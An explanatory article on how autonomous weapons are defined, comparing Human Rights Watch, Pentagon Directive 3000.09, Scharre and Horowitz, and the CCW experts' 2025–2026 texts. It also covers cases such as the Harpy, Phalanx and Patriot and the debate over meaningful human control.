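# Human out of the loop: how autonomous weapons are defined

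## What do "in", "on" and "out of the loop" mean?

An autonomous weapon is, roughly, a weapon that picks out its own targets and attacks them. Soldiers, lawyers and campaigners commonly sort weapons with some automatic functions by the part a person plays in each attack. The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, settles on an action, acts, and then takes in information again. A human is "in the loop" if the machine attacks a target only after a person has chosen or approved it. A human is "on the loop" if the machine selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is "out of the loop" if the machine, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets with no person intervening in real time.

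Most uses of these phrases draw on three sets of definitions. One appeared in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a call for a ban that the campaigning organisation published with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. In the same week of November 2012, the US Department of Defense (2012) issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which has its own categories. The third set comes from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the directive, according to the introduction to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The three sets agree about most weapons but differ on borderline cases, usually because of a few words in the definitions.

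### The steps of an attack

Suppose a warship's radar picks up a fast-moving object. Before the ship can destroy it, a person or a machine has to find the object, identify it (a missile, an airliner, a flock of birds), select it from the other objects on the screen, decide to attack it, and fire. A person or a machine then has to assess the result and decide whether to fire again. The US military's version of this list is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess, and officers often call it the kill chain.

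A person can be involved in any of these steps, and in modern combat machines already perform several of them. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe a fighter pilot attacking an aircraft too far away to see. A computer identifies the potential target, mostly from radar data, and the pilot has no picture of it. The pilot considers the computer's report along with the aircraft's altitude, speed and electronic identification signals, then decides whether to attack. Once launched, the missile steers itself to the target, and the pilot cannot call it back. Machines do most of the work of finding the target, much of the work of identifying it and all of the steering. Scharre and Horowitz still place the human in the loop, because a person decided that this particular aircraft or group of aircraft should be attacked.

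Most definitions are based on two functions, choosing a particular target and using force against it, which the literature abbreviates to "select and engage". Scharre noted in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014) that the Pentagon, Human Rights Watch, a UN special rapporteur and the International Committee of the Red Cross had all singled out these functions, in slightly different words. Selecting a target includes deciding to engage it. The current edition of the Department of Defense directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, "for engagement". Under this definition, a computer that only shows an officer a list of candidates has not selected a target.

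Assessment gets less attention in the definitions, but it matters to anyone on the loop. Scharre pointed out that an operator may not know a defensive system is malfunctioning until it has attacked something it should not have. The operator may therefore have no reason to prevent another shot until they see the result of the last one.

### The definitions of 2012 and their revision

Human Rights Watch presented the loop categories as a common way of sorting robotic weapons. It defined in-the-loop weapons as robots that can "select targets and deliver force only with a human command". On-the-loop weapons do both under the oversight of an operator who can override them. Out-of-the-loop weapons can do both "without any human input or interaction". All three categories cover only unmanned weapons, starting with the remote-controlled drone.

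Human Rights Watch then based its case for a ban on a wider term, "fully autonomous weapon", which covers any out-of-the-loop weapon and any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. In support, a footnote quotes Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but wanted a human override. He warned that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp to approve an engagement". But an operator who approves engagements is in the loop, not on it. Thurnher's warning therefore covers weapons that the definition leaves out, since Human Rights Watch did not extend "fully autonomous" to weapons that need an operator's approval, even if the operator gives it without thinking. Applying the wider term also requires judging the quality of the supervision, which cannot be done from a description of the hardware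 alone.

The Pentagon's categories serve a different purpose. Directive 3000.09 is an internal policy, and its definitions help to settle which weapons three senior officials must approve before formal development and again before fielding. The word "loop" does not appear in the 2023 text. Its categories are these:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one for which an operator selects the individual targets or specific target groups, and which "is intended to only engage" those.
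- An autonomous weapon system is one that, after someone has activated it, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

Supervised weapons are thus a kind of autonomous weapon, not an intermediate category. The semi-autonomous category is also broad. The machine may acquire, track and identify potential targets, alert an operator to them, rank the ones already selected, time the shot and guide the munition, provided that the operator decides which targets to attack. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, explains that this category includes certain guided missiles, which use autonomous functions to strike targets that a human has identified.

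The definition of an autonomous weapon also depends on what the weapon can do, while the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its makers and users intend it to do. Two missiles with nearly the same seeker can therefore fall into different categories if one force fires its missile at a ship it has already found and another sends its missile to search for one.

The 2012 edition of the directive used the phrase "by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists recorded at the time, and called its supervised category "human-supervised". The 2023 edition drops "human" in both places. A second machine still cannot act as the operator of the first, because the glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that a defence official described the new edition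 as a clarification and not a major change.

Officials do not always keep to the directive's terms. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June 2026, reports that a Pentagon official described the directive as keeping a human operator "in the loop". That is wrong by the definitions above, because the directive allows autonomous weapons with senior approval or within listed exceptions. For all weapons, it requires only that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that people routinely conflate the directive's terms. The terms may also change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an updated directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

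### Three dimensions of autonomy

Governments held their first multilateral talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014. Scharre wrote afterwards that there was confusion throughout the meeting about what the participants were discussing. He attributed it to the word "autonomy", which he said refers to three separate things. He and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, developed the idea in their 2015 paper, and Scharre kept it in his 2018 book *Army of None*.

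One dimension of autonomy is the task. Scharre and Horowitz argue that it is "meaningless" to call a machine autonomous without naming the task it performs. An autonomous car, for example, may drive itself while a person still chooses the destination.

The loop phrases describe another dimension, the human's relation to the machine while it performs that task. In Scharre's general scheme, a machine with a human in the loop performs a function for a while, then stops and waits for a person. With a human on the loop, it carries on by itself, but someone monitors it and can step in. With a human out of the loop, it carries on and no one can intervene. The task has to be specified first because the human's role can differ between tasks, even for the same weapon. The fighter pilot's missile does not stop and wait for anybody after launch, so the human is out of the loop for homing but in the loop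 for selecting the target.

The remaining dimension is the machine's sophistication. People tend to use "automatic" for devices with simple mechanical responses, such as tripwires or old thermostats, "automated" for more complex systems that follow rules, and "autonomous" for machines that learn or behave in ways nobody could predict by reading their code. Scharre and Horowitz concede that there are no clear boundaries between these degrees.

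Because the dimensions are independent, a machine's sophistication does not determine whether a human is in the loop. Scharre compares a landmine with a toaster. Both work by a simple mechanical switch and run without a person once activated, but their tasks carry very different risks. (The Pentagon's directive does not cover mines.) The fighter's radar, computer and missile are far more sophisticated than a mine, yet a pilot still picks the target.

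Better software therefore does not by itself move a weapon from one loop category to another. According to Scharre, armed forces let supervised missile defences fire by themselves because incoming rockets and missiles leave too little time for a person to approve each shot. The sophistication of the machines had little to do with that decision. Better software may still encourage such a change, since a military that trusts a machine to tell a tank from a bus will probably be more tempted to let it choose which to attack.

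### Where the vocabularies part

The table sets the three vocabularies side by side, with the test that each applies to its most autonomous class in the last row.

| | Human Rights Watch | Department of Defense | Scharre and Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person chooses or approves the target | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | In the loop (semi-autonomous) |
| The machine selects and attacks; a person watches and can stop it | On the loop, but "fully autonomous" if supervision is very limited | Autonomous (operator-supervised) | On the loop (human-supervised autonomous) |
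| The machine selects and attacks; nobody can step in | Out of the loop, "fully autonomous" | Autonomous | Out of the loop ("fully autonomous") |
| Test for the most autonomous class | No human input or interaction | No further intervention needed after activation | Humans cannot monitor and intervene |

The definitions differ most over the middle row. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had, or were developing, defences able to select and attack incoming weapons under human supervision. Under the directive, all of these are autonomous weapon systems. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and treated automatic defences as precursors. Scharre and Horowitz also started from the premise that autonomous weapons, however defined, "generally do not exist today", and held that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons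 was almost certainly wrong. That position is hard to reconcile with the directive, which Scharre had helped to write. Whether a government is telling the truth when it says it has no autonomous weapons may therefore depend on the definition used.

The definitions also leave unclear when the human's part ends. Taken literally, "without any human input" describes no weapon, since a person has to switch on or launch every one. Human Rights Watch presumably meant no input into the attack itself, and elsewhere in the same report it used the looser phrase "without human intervention". The American wording avoids this problem by counting only "further" intervention after activation, but the directive's glossary does not define "activated". Switching on a weapon ten seconds before a missile arrives and switching one on for a month at sea both count as activation, although the person in the first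 case knows far more about what the weapon will hit.

The directive's phrase "without further intervention" describes a weapon that does not need a person, while Scharre's out-of-the-loop class covers weapons that a person cannot stop. A defensive system that needs no help, but that someone beside it can switch off, is therefore autonomous in the Pentagon's terms but not out of the loop in Scharre's.

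### One gun, three settings

Scharre reports that the American Aegis ship defences and the land-based Patriot missile system both have modes that keep a person in the loop and wartime modes that put the person on the loop.

In the gun's most restrictive setting, the radar finds an object, the computer uses its speed and course to classify it as a threat, and the track appears on a console. The gun does not fire until an officer presses a key. The human is in the loop, and the Pentagon would call this semi-autonomous operation.

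Now the officer turns a switch. The radar, the computer and the criteria for a threat stay the same, but the gun fires as soon as a track meets the criteria, unless the officer presses stop. The human is now on the loop. If the officer hesitates or the console freezes, the gun will fire at anything that meets the criteria, whether or not it is a missile. Before the switch was turned, the gun would not have fired in either case, and the ship would have been undefended.

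Finally, the officer leaves the switch where it is and goes below, and nobody takes over the console. The gun has not changed, but the human is now out of the loop. Scharre and Horowitz's test gives that answer as long as nobody could get back in time to intervene. Human Rights Watch would surely call the gun fully autonomous, even though a person turned the switch. Under the Pentagon's definition, it was already an autonomous weapon system when the officer was at the console. It is less clear whether it is still an *operator-supervised* one, because that definition concerns what the design lets operators do, and the stop key still works.

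Under the directive, the answer affects whether a weapon needs senior review. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons from this review when they defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack and fire only at objects, not people. A gun with no one at its console would have trouble qualifying. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. A gun that can be switched to such a mode would fall outside it, even if an officer approved every shot the gun ever fired.

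## Which weapons count as autonomous?

The quickest way to classify a weapon is to ask who selected the target it hit. Under Scharre's version of this test, a weapon is semi-autonomous if a person chose the specific target or group of targets, and autonomous if the machine did.

### Who selected this target?

The American HARM is a missile that homes on the signals of enemy radars. If a pilot fires it at a radar that someone has already located and decided to destroy, its sensor improves its aim but does not choose between candidates. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a legal study from the University of Exeter, the missile therefore does not select a target, and the human is in the loop. The human is no longer in the loop if the crew widens the area in which such a missile may lock on, so that it can attack any radar of a certain type.

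The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, also destroys radars, but its crew doesn't choose which one. They launch it into an area, where it circles, compares the signals it receives with a library of hostile ones, and attacks a match without further confirmation. People choose only the category of target, the area and the time. In 2014 Scharre knew of only one other fully autonomous weapon, the PMK-2, a naval mine that releases a torpedo.

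Such weapons stayed rare even though the technology existed. In the 1980s the US Navy had a Tomahawk missile that searched for Soviet ships beyond the horizon, but officers later recalled that nobody had really understood how to use it. Crews did not know where to fire it unless they knew where the ships were, and with better information the Navy would have wanted an ordinary homing missile. The Harpy's successor, the Harop, has a person in the loop.

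Landmines are hard to classify. The person who lays a mine does not choose who steps on it, but the mine does not choose in any ordinary sense either, because it explodes under whatever presses on it. Sari excludes mines from the autonomous class for this reason, and the United States has argued that a separate protocol already covers them. Still, matching a radar signal against a library is only a more discriminating kind of trigger, and it is hard to say how discriminating a trigger must be before the weapon counts as choosing its target.

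In NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, selecting a target is a long process of narrowing down. Political leaders approve sets of targets, staff develop and check candidates, lawyers and commanders validate them, and someone confirms the target's identity just before the attack. The Harpy performs only the last step. Asking who selected the target therefore works as a test only if "target" means the particular object the weapon struck, not the category it belonged to.

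### Automatic or autonomous?

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy and more than twenty other states use against incoming missiles. During an engagement it searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks the result without operator input. Because it selects its own targets, it is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, and it counts as operator-supervised if someone can stop it in time. The same is true of Israel's Iron Dome whenever it fires without waiting for approval.

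Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) classified both as "automatic" instead. The organisation reasoned that such defences only carry out pre-programmed steps in "a structured environment", a description it took from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

Pre-programming and a "structured environment" do not reliably distinguish Phalanx from the Harpy. The Harpy is pre-programmed too, since people wrote its library of signals in advance. "Structured environment" describes where a weapon works, and the surroundings can change while the software stays the same. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing the pilots. Scharre notes that most people would call the Patriot merely automated, yet a major cause of the shootdowns was that people did not fully understand how it worked.

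Human Rights Watch had noticed a real difference in risk. Phalanx fires at missiles, mostly in places with few civilians, and that is a good reason to regulate it lightly, as the Pentagon also does. Because this reason concerns what Phalanx fires at and where, a ban could explicitly exempt missile defences without anyone having to claim that they do not select their targets.

### When the target group scatters

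The semi-autonomous category also has a weak point, because the directive lets operators select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla, instead of each individual target. Tan infers from the repeated word "particular" that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, but finds no rule for how tightly bound the group has to be.

Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted from the air 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is uncertain whether the drones may now hunt them one by one. Tan thinks that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgement behind the original choice, and that it would be unclear how to hold the commander responsible for an unlawful strike.

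Whether the drones count as autonomous probably depends largely on how they recognise the tanks. If a sensor has tracked each tank since the commander chose the formation, the tanks are still the commander's targets wherever they have driven. If the drones have only a search area and a general description of a tank, they will attack any tank they find there, including one from another unit. They are then doing what the Harpy does, although neither the hardware nor the order has changed since launch. The directive's definition depends on what a weapon "is intended" to engage, which gives a commander little help in deciding when a weapon has become autonomous.

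The White House order of June 2026 gave the Pentagon a chance to settle such cases, and Tan urged the department to do so without rewriting the whole directive. The order's 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Sari was still using the 2023 definitions in August.

### What a weapon can do and how its users employ it

Some weapons can do more than their users allow. According to Tan, the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has advertised it as having an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on each attack, which puts the operator in the loop. The Altius would therefore be autonomous under a definition based on capability but semi-autonomous under one based on use.

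Outsiders trying to classify an attack afterward face the same problem with less information. In March 2020, during Libya's civil war, government forces reportedly used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against convoys and retreating fighters. A UN panel of experts said the drone had a true "fire, forget and find" capability, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says an operator is supposed to carry out every part of a precision strike.

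There is only weak evidence on whether the Kargu-2 or an operator picked the target in any particular strike. The panel's phrase describes only what the drone could do. A drone with no data link may have found its own target, or it may have been completing an attack on one that an operator had already marked. STM's statement does not settle the question either, because the company has an interest in the answer and described the drone's intended use, which Libyan crews may not have followed.

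The reported capability of Russia's V2U is clearer, but the information comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. After Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area before attacking. It can reportedly use onboard AI to perceive, select and attack targets even where jamming cuts off radio control. If so, it is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. Its crews could still choose a target themselves, so the reports are better evidence that the V2U can select targets than that it did so in any particular attack.

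### Broad and narrow definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons broadly as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. The American definition is nearly the same. Both definitions include simple machines as well as sophisticated ones.

China proposed a much narrower set of criteria in a working paper for the Geneva talks in 2018. To count as autonomous, a weapon had to be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, and be impossible to terminate once started. It also had to attack regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from its surroundings in ways that exceeded human expectations. British military doctrine of the 2010s also set a high threshold, reserving "autonomous" for machines that could understand "higher-level intent". In 2018 the UK told the Geneva talks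 that a system like Phalanx could detect a target from parameters set by its controller, but could not detect and select one by its own reasoning.

Both governments have since accepted broader language. In 2022 and 2023, the UK joined the United States in papers centred on identifying, selecting and engaging targets. In September 2026, China joined the consensus on a text centred on the same functions. This is weaker evidence that China has changed its position, since a state can accept a working text without adopting it as its own policy.

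The table applies the four definitions to the same weapons.

| | United States | Red Cross | UK, 2010s | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM fired at a chosen radar | No | No | No | No |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Landmine | Outside the directive | Arguable | No | No |
| Phalanx, firing by itself under supervision | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| What a ban on the whole class would cover | Harpy, supervised defences | The same, perhaps mines | No known weapon | No known weapon |

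A ban on every weapon that meets the American definition would cover defences that many navies rely on, which helps to explain why a broad definition usually comes with a narrower prohibition. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), for example, asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. These rules would allow Phalanx and the Harpy to stay in service but prohibit a drone sent to find and kill soldiers. They would also prohibit an autonomous weapon from attacking a civilian bus that had carried troops, because the bus might have returned to civilian use by the time of the strike.

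A ban based on China's criteria would barely constrain armed forces. Few would want a weapon that they could not stop and that attacked regardless of the target, and the law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. Even an old landmine, which fails the criteria mainly because it does not learn, comes closer to meeting them than the Harpy does. It is lethal, nobody controls it, it may be impossible to switch off and it explodes no matter who triggers it.

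Scharre argues for the low threshold because people can apply it by looking at what the person did and what the machine did, without judging how clever the software is. The Patriot incidents also suggest that a weapon can be dangerous without being clever. People tend to stop calling a machine intelligent once they have built it, so governments that wait for something like human reasoning before calling a weapon autonomous may gradually hand over decisions without noticing.

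The high threshold has some merit too, because complexity is a risk in itself. Complex machines are harder for their operators to understand and may interact with their surroundings in unexpected ways. A high threshold also keeps the discussion away from weapons that states have used for decades with little objection. But nobody has shown where that threshold should be. The low threshold seems the better basis for a definition, as long as the rules attached to it distinguish a missile defence system from a drone that targets people.

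### The rolling text of December 2025

Governments have argued over these thresholds mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. From 2024 its group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised after each round of talks. The group's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weaponry and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" while no human operator intervenes in those tasks.

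Because the definition refers to a combination, the sensor, computer and launcher can be in different places and still form one system. The definition also seems to include supervised weapons, because an operator who watches Phalanx and does nothing has not intervened. Launching a weapon does not count as intervening in the three tasks either.

The verbs were harder to agree on. In 2019 the experts had agreed on "identification, selection or engagement", and a November 2024 draft used "identify and/or select, and engage". In May 2025 the chair dropped "identify" because selecting a target normally includes identifying it. Some states objected that identifying and selecting were distinct phases, and the December text restored the word. With "and" between the verbs, a weapon falls outside the description if a person performs any one of the tasks.

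It therefore matters what "identify" means, and Sari found at least five uses of it in the talks. Most guided weapons can identify a target if the word means detecting an object with a sensor, but hardly any can if it means judging that the object is a lawful military target, and the description would then cover almost nothing. The ICRC had suggested a definition between these extremes, in which the system scans for potential targets and matches them against a profile. The December text restored the verb but left that definition out. Sari proposes putting less weight on the verbs and more on how the work is divided between operator and system.

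Subparagraph A provides that a system can count as autonomous even if a human sets the parameters of its targets. Without this rule, a government could argue that the Harpy is not autonomous because people wrote its library of radar signals. That argument would exempt every existing weapon, since none creates its own categories of target. But some delegations feared that the rule would also count homing and fire-and-forget missiles as autonomous.

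Subparagraph B deals with the word "lethal", which the group inherited from its mandate. A system fits the description even if people can use it without killing anyone, for instance to destroy equipment. An earlier draft defined lethality as the capacity to cause death to a person, but the chair removed that definition in September 2025. If the definition had stayed, governments could have disputed whether a weapon built to destroy radars was lethal, even though radars have crews.

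Subparagraph C leaves the description open to change, including "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", but doesn't name any. Missile defences are an obvious candidate, and a state that wanted to protect them could accept the broad description now and seek an exemption later.

### What changed by September 2026

The most important addition to the international text came in March 2026, and the draft of 5 June expanded it. It excludes a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". This answered the worry about homing missiles, because a HARM missile fired at a chosen radar is excluded. It also brought the Pentagon's idea of a specific target group, and the weakness in that idea, into the text.

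Ireland called the exclusion a loophole at the group's last session, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ireland argued that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels. Tan's scattered tanks are an example. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh preferred the wording "a group of specific targets", to make clear that people had determined each target and not just a category. South Korea wanted to add "with lethal force" to the opening sentence, which Panama and Ireland opposed.

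On 4 September, shortly before the group adopted its report by consensus, the chair explained for the record how states should read the characterization, which was by then paragraph 25. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description. The purpose a system was designed for and its primary function are irrelevant; the group had considered proposals to use such criteria and had not adopted them. A "specific group of targets" is one that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. If they set only a category and the system finds the members, the characterization covers that system.

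On this reading, the Harpy and Phalanx count as autonomous weapons, but a HARM fired at a chosen radar does not. The Altius is harder to classify. It has the capability, but it is excluded when an operator approves each target, because personnel have then determined that target. The chair wanted states to read the provisions together, so the same drone would probably be excluded in one attack and included in the next. The chair's statement set no time limit on a group of targets, so the case of the tanks that scatter remains unresolved.

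The characterization stayed broad, but some of the rules attached to it were dropped. Under the December text, states were not to manufacture, acquire or transfer systems that cannot comply with the laws of war. The chair deleted that paragraph on 3 September, explaining that some delegations could not accept "shall" and that "should" might weaken existing obligations, according to the United Nations transcript. The July draft had already omitted the restriction to military objects, which the ICRC regretted, and it contained no ban on targeting people. The requirement of human judgement and control remained. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations.

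### The mandate of November 2026

The experts recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse their text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, although it did not reflect all the progress made. At a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria argued that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

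The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Ziegler (2026) reproduces two very different accounts of it in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, announced a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of lethal autonomous weapons and called it a significant step forward. The news service Swissinfo reported that the parties had failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, which nearly 100 countries supported and others, including the United States, opposed. The two accounts are compatible because an "instrument" need not be a treaty.

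## When does human supervision of a weapon amount to control?

An operator with a working stop button can still have almost no influence on what the weapon attacks. For this reason, Human Rights Watch counted weapons with very limited supervision as fully autonomous. Jeffrey Thurnher, the army lawyer who warned against "rubber stamp" oversight, nevertheless opposed a ban. He and Schmitt argued in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that a ban had no good basis in law or policy and might rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians than the alternatives.

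They also expected the United States to stop keeping a person in the loop for lethal attacks. Remotely operated aircraft need large crews, an enemy can jam the link to the operator, and future combat may be too fast for people to keep up. Thurnher wanted such weapons to have a human override, but if combat outpaces the operator, the override will be least useful in the fights where armed forces most want the weapon.

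### A time budget

The figures in this example are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any missile defence. A ship detects a missile 20 km away, flying straight towards it at 300 metres per second, so the missile will arrive in about 67 seconds. If an operator needs 15 seconds to look at a track on the screen, compare it with whatever else they know, and decide, one operator can approve four shots in that time, with about seven seconds to spare.

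If eight missiles arrive together, approving a shot at each would take two minutes, and the missiles would hit the ship long before that. The captain therefore has a strong reason to let the system fire by itself and leave the operator with a veto.

The switch may save the ship, but it gives the operator no more time. They can still examine only four of the eight tracks, and the system fires at the other four before anyone has checked them. The operator is formally on the loop for all eight engagements, but for half of them is merely present. If the missiles fly at 900 metres per second, they arrive in 22 seconds, and the operator has time to decide on only one of the eight tracks.

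Even these numbers are high, because they are calculated as if the operator could keep deciding until impact. If the ship has to fire while the missile is still 5 km away, the operator has 50 seconds against the slower missile, enough for three decisions.

A navy could regain some control by adding operators. Two operators dividing the screen could approve all eight shots against the slower missiles, but the faster ones would require eight operators. One operator could instead approve all eight shots in a single 15-second decision, which the Pentagon's idea of a "specific target group" arguably allows. The operator would then be in the loop without having looked closely at any single missile, and if one of the eight tracks were an airliner, the system would fire at it too.

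Armed forces settle for a veto because of the speed required. How much control the veto gives a person depends on how many tracks they can check and what information they have to check them against.

### What the operator knows

Requiring a person to approve each shot does not guarantee control, any more than giving them a veto does. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Asaro. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. This person is in the loop by the usual definition, because a human fires every shot, but has no idea what the weapon is hitting or why.

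A fighter pilot who attacks an unseen aircraft also depends on machines for nearly everything but, unlike the person with the light bulb, has a basis for refusing to attack. Horowitz and Scharre think the pilot is in control because the pilot combines the sensor data with other knowledge about the weapon, the possible targets and the situation, and can conclude that a particular attack would be wrong.

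In 2003, Patriot systems shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and Scharre cite these shootdowns as a real case of the "accountability gap" that critics fear, in which people built and deployed the weapon but a malfunctioning system chose the targets, so it's possible that nobody would be held responsible for the error.

Requiring a crew to approve each shot may not prevent such errors. In both of the Patriot's modes, approval and veto, the crew relies heavily on the computer's output. If the computer labels a friendly jet as an incoming missile, a crew that believes the label will approve the shot in approval mode and won't stop it in veto mode. Approval mode does protect the jet if the crew is unsure, because the system won't fire unless they act. But the crew needs some reason to question the label, such as a radio call or a flight plan.

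Automation bias, which is undue trust in a machine's advice, makes that doubt less likely. In its December 2025 text, the GGE on LAWS asked states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", and to provide understandable interfaces and training. The Department of Defense's directive is a little more specific, requiring an interface that reports the system's status and shows which actions the operator must take and which the system will take.

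Operators can also trust the machine too little. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018), a study of how NATO forces plan attacks, lists this mistrust as a risk alongside automation bias. An operator may lose the ship by vetoing shots needed to defend it. Telling operators to be more sceptical is therefore not much of a remedy. They need to know when this particular system tends to be wrong.

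Supervisors also need a working way to stop the weapon. The 2012 edition of the Pentagon's directive exempted supervised defences from senior review only if people were stationed with the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. Scharre points out that the 2023 edition dropped this condition. A supervisor may now sit elsewhere and act over a network, and the Pentagon may put a supervised weapon on an uncrewed vessel without senior review. The supervisor's formal role is unchanged, but supervising remotely depends on a link that can fail or that an enemy can jam.

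The Geneva experts' draft of July 2024 defined autonomous weapons to include those that needed only "nominal human input after activation". Article 36, a British campaigning organisation, supported this wording in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) as a guard against bad-faith interpretations. The December 2025 description has no such wording, so a state could argue that an operator who approved every target without looking at it had intervened, and that the weapon was therefore not autonomous.

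### Rival standards

Article 36 had proposed a different approach in 2013, when it introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a paper on British policy. As Horowitz and Scharre summarise it, the people responsible for an attack need adequate information about the target area, why the system has suggested an object as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

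The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of experts critical of such weapons, proposed a stricter standard in 2014. It wanted the commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate on the target, and a way to suspend the attack quickly. The operator facing eight missiles could not meet that standard. Horowitz and Scharre object that hardly anyone has ever met it, because commanders have lacked a complete view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult and could not recall projectiles such as rocks after launching them.

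Their own version has three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
- They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it.

These conditions do not require a decision about every shot. Horowitz and Scharre hold that people control a supervised missile defence by setting its rules of engagement, deciding when to activate it, and switching it off if circumstances change. On this view, the captain in the example may well have meaningful control over the ship's defence, even though half of the tracks go unchecked.

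Supporters of "meaningful human control" disagree about its legal force. Some regard it as a design principle that helps weapons comply with the existing laws of war. Others regard it as a separate rule, so that a weapon without such control would be illegal even if it distinguished soldiers from civilians perfectly. They argue that killing involves moral judgements, such as how many civilian deaths a military gain can justify, and that people ought to make these judgements even if a machine could produce the same answers.

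The Department of Defense's own standard requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". A commander can exercise that judgment well before an attack, by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what, so the standard doesn't require a human in the loop. The weapon must then complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from the operator.

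Scharre notes that the 2012 edition limited only the time, and concludes from the new wording that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits on both time and geography. But the new edition relaxes the standard for testing and training, which once had to "ensure" that weapons would function as anticipated and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will.

The Geneva text of December 2025 uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". Under the GGE on LAWS formula, a human has to assess the legal obligations. States should limit the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements that a system can undertake by itself. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention.

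None of these measures requires anyone to approve a target. They may not require anyone to watch either, because under them states should ensure that a system can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A Harpy could plausibly satisfy the whole list with the human out of the loop if it were sent to attack one type of military radar along an empty stretch of coast, with a timer to destroy it after two hours.

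Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the text directed states to preserve control but did not clearly prohibit weapons that inherently lacked it. The organisation was less concerned about which term the experts chose.

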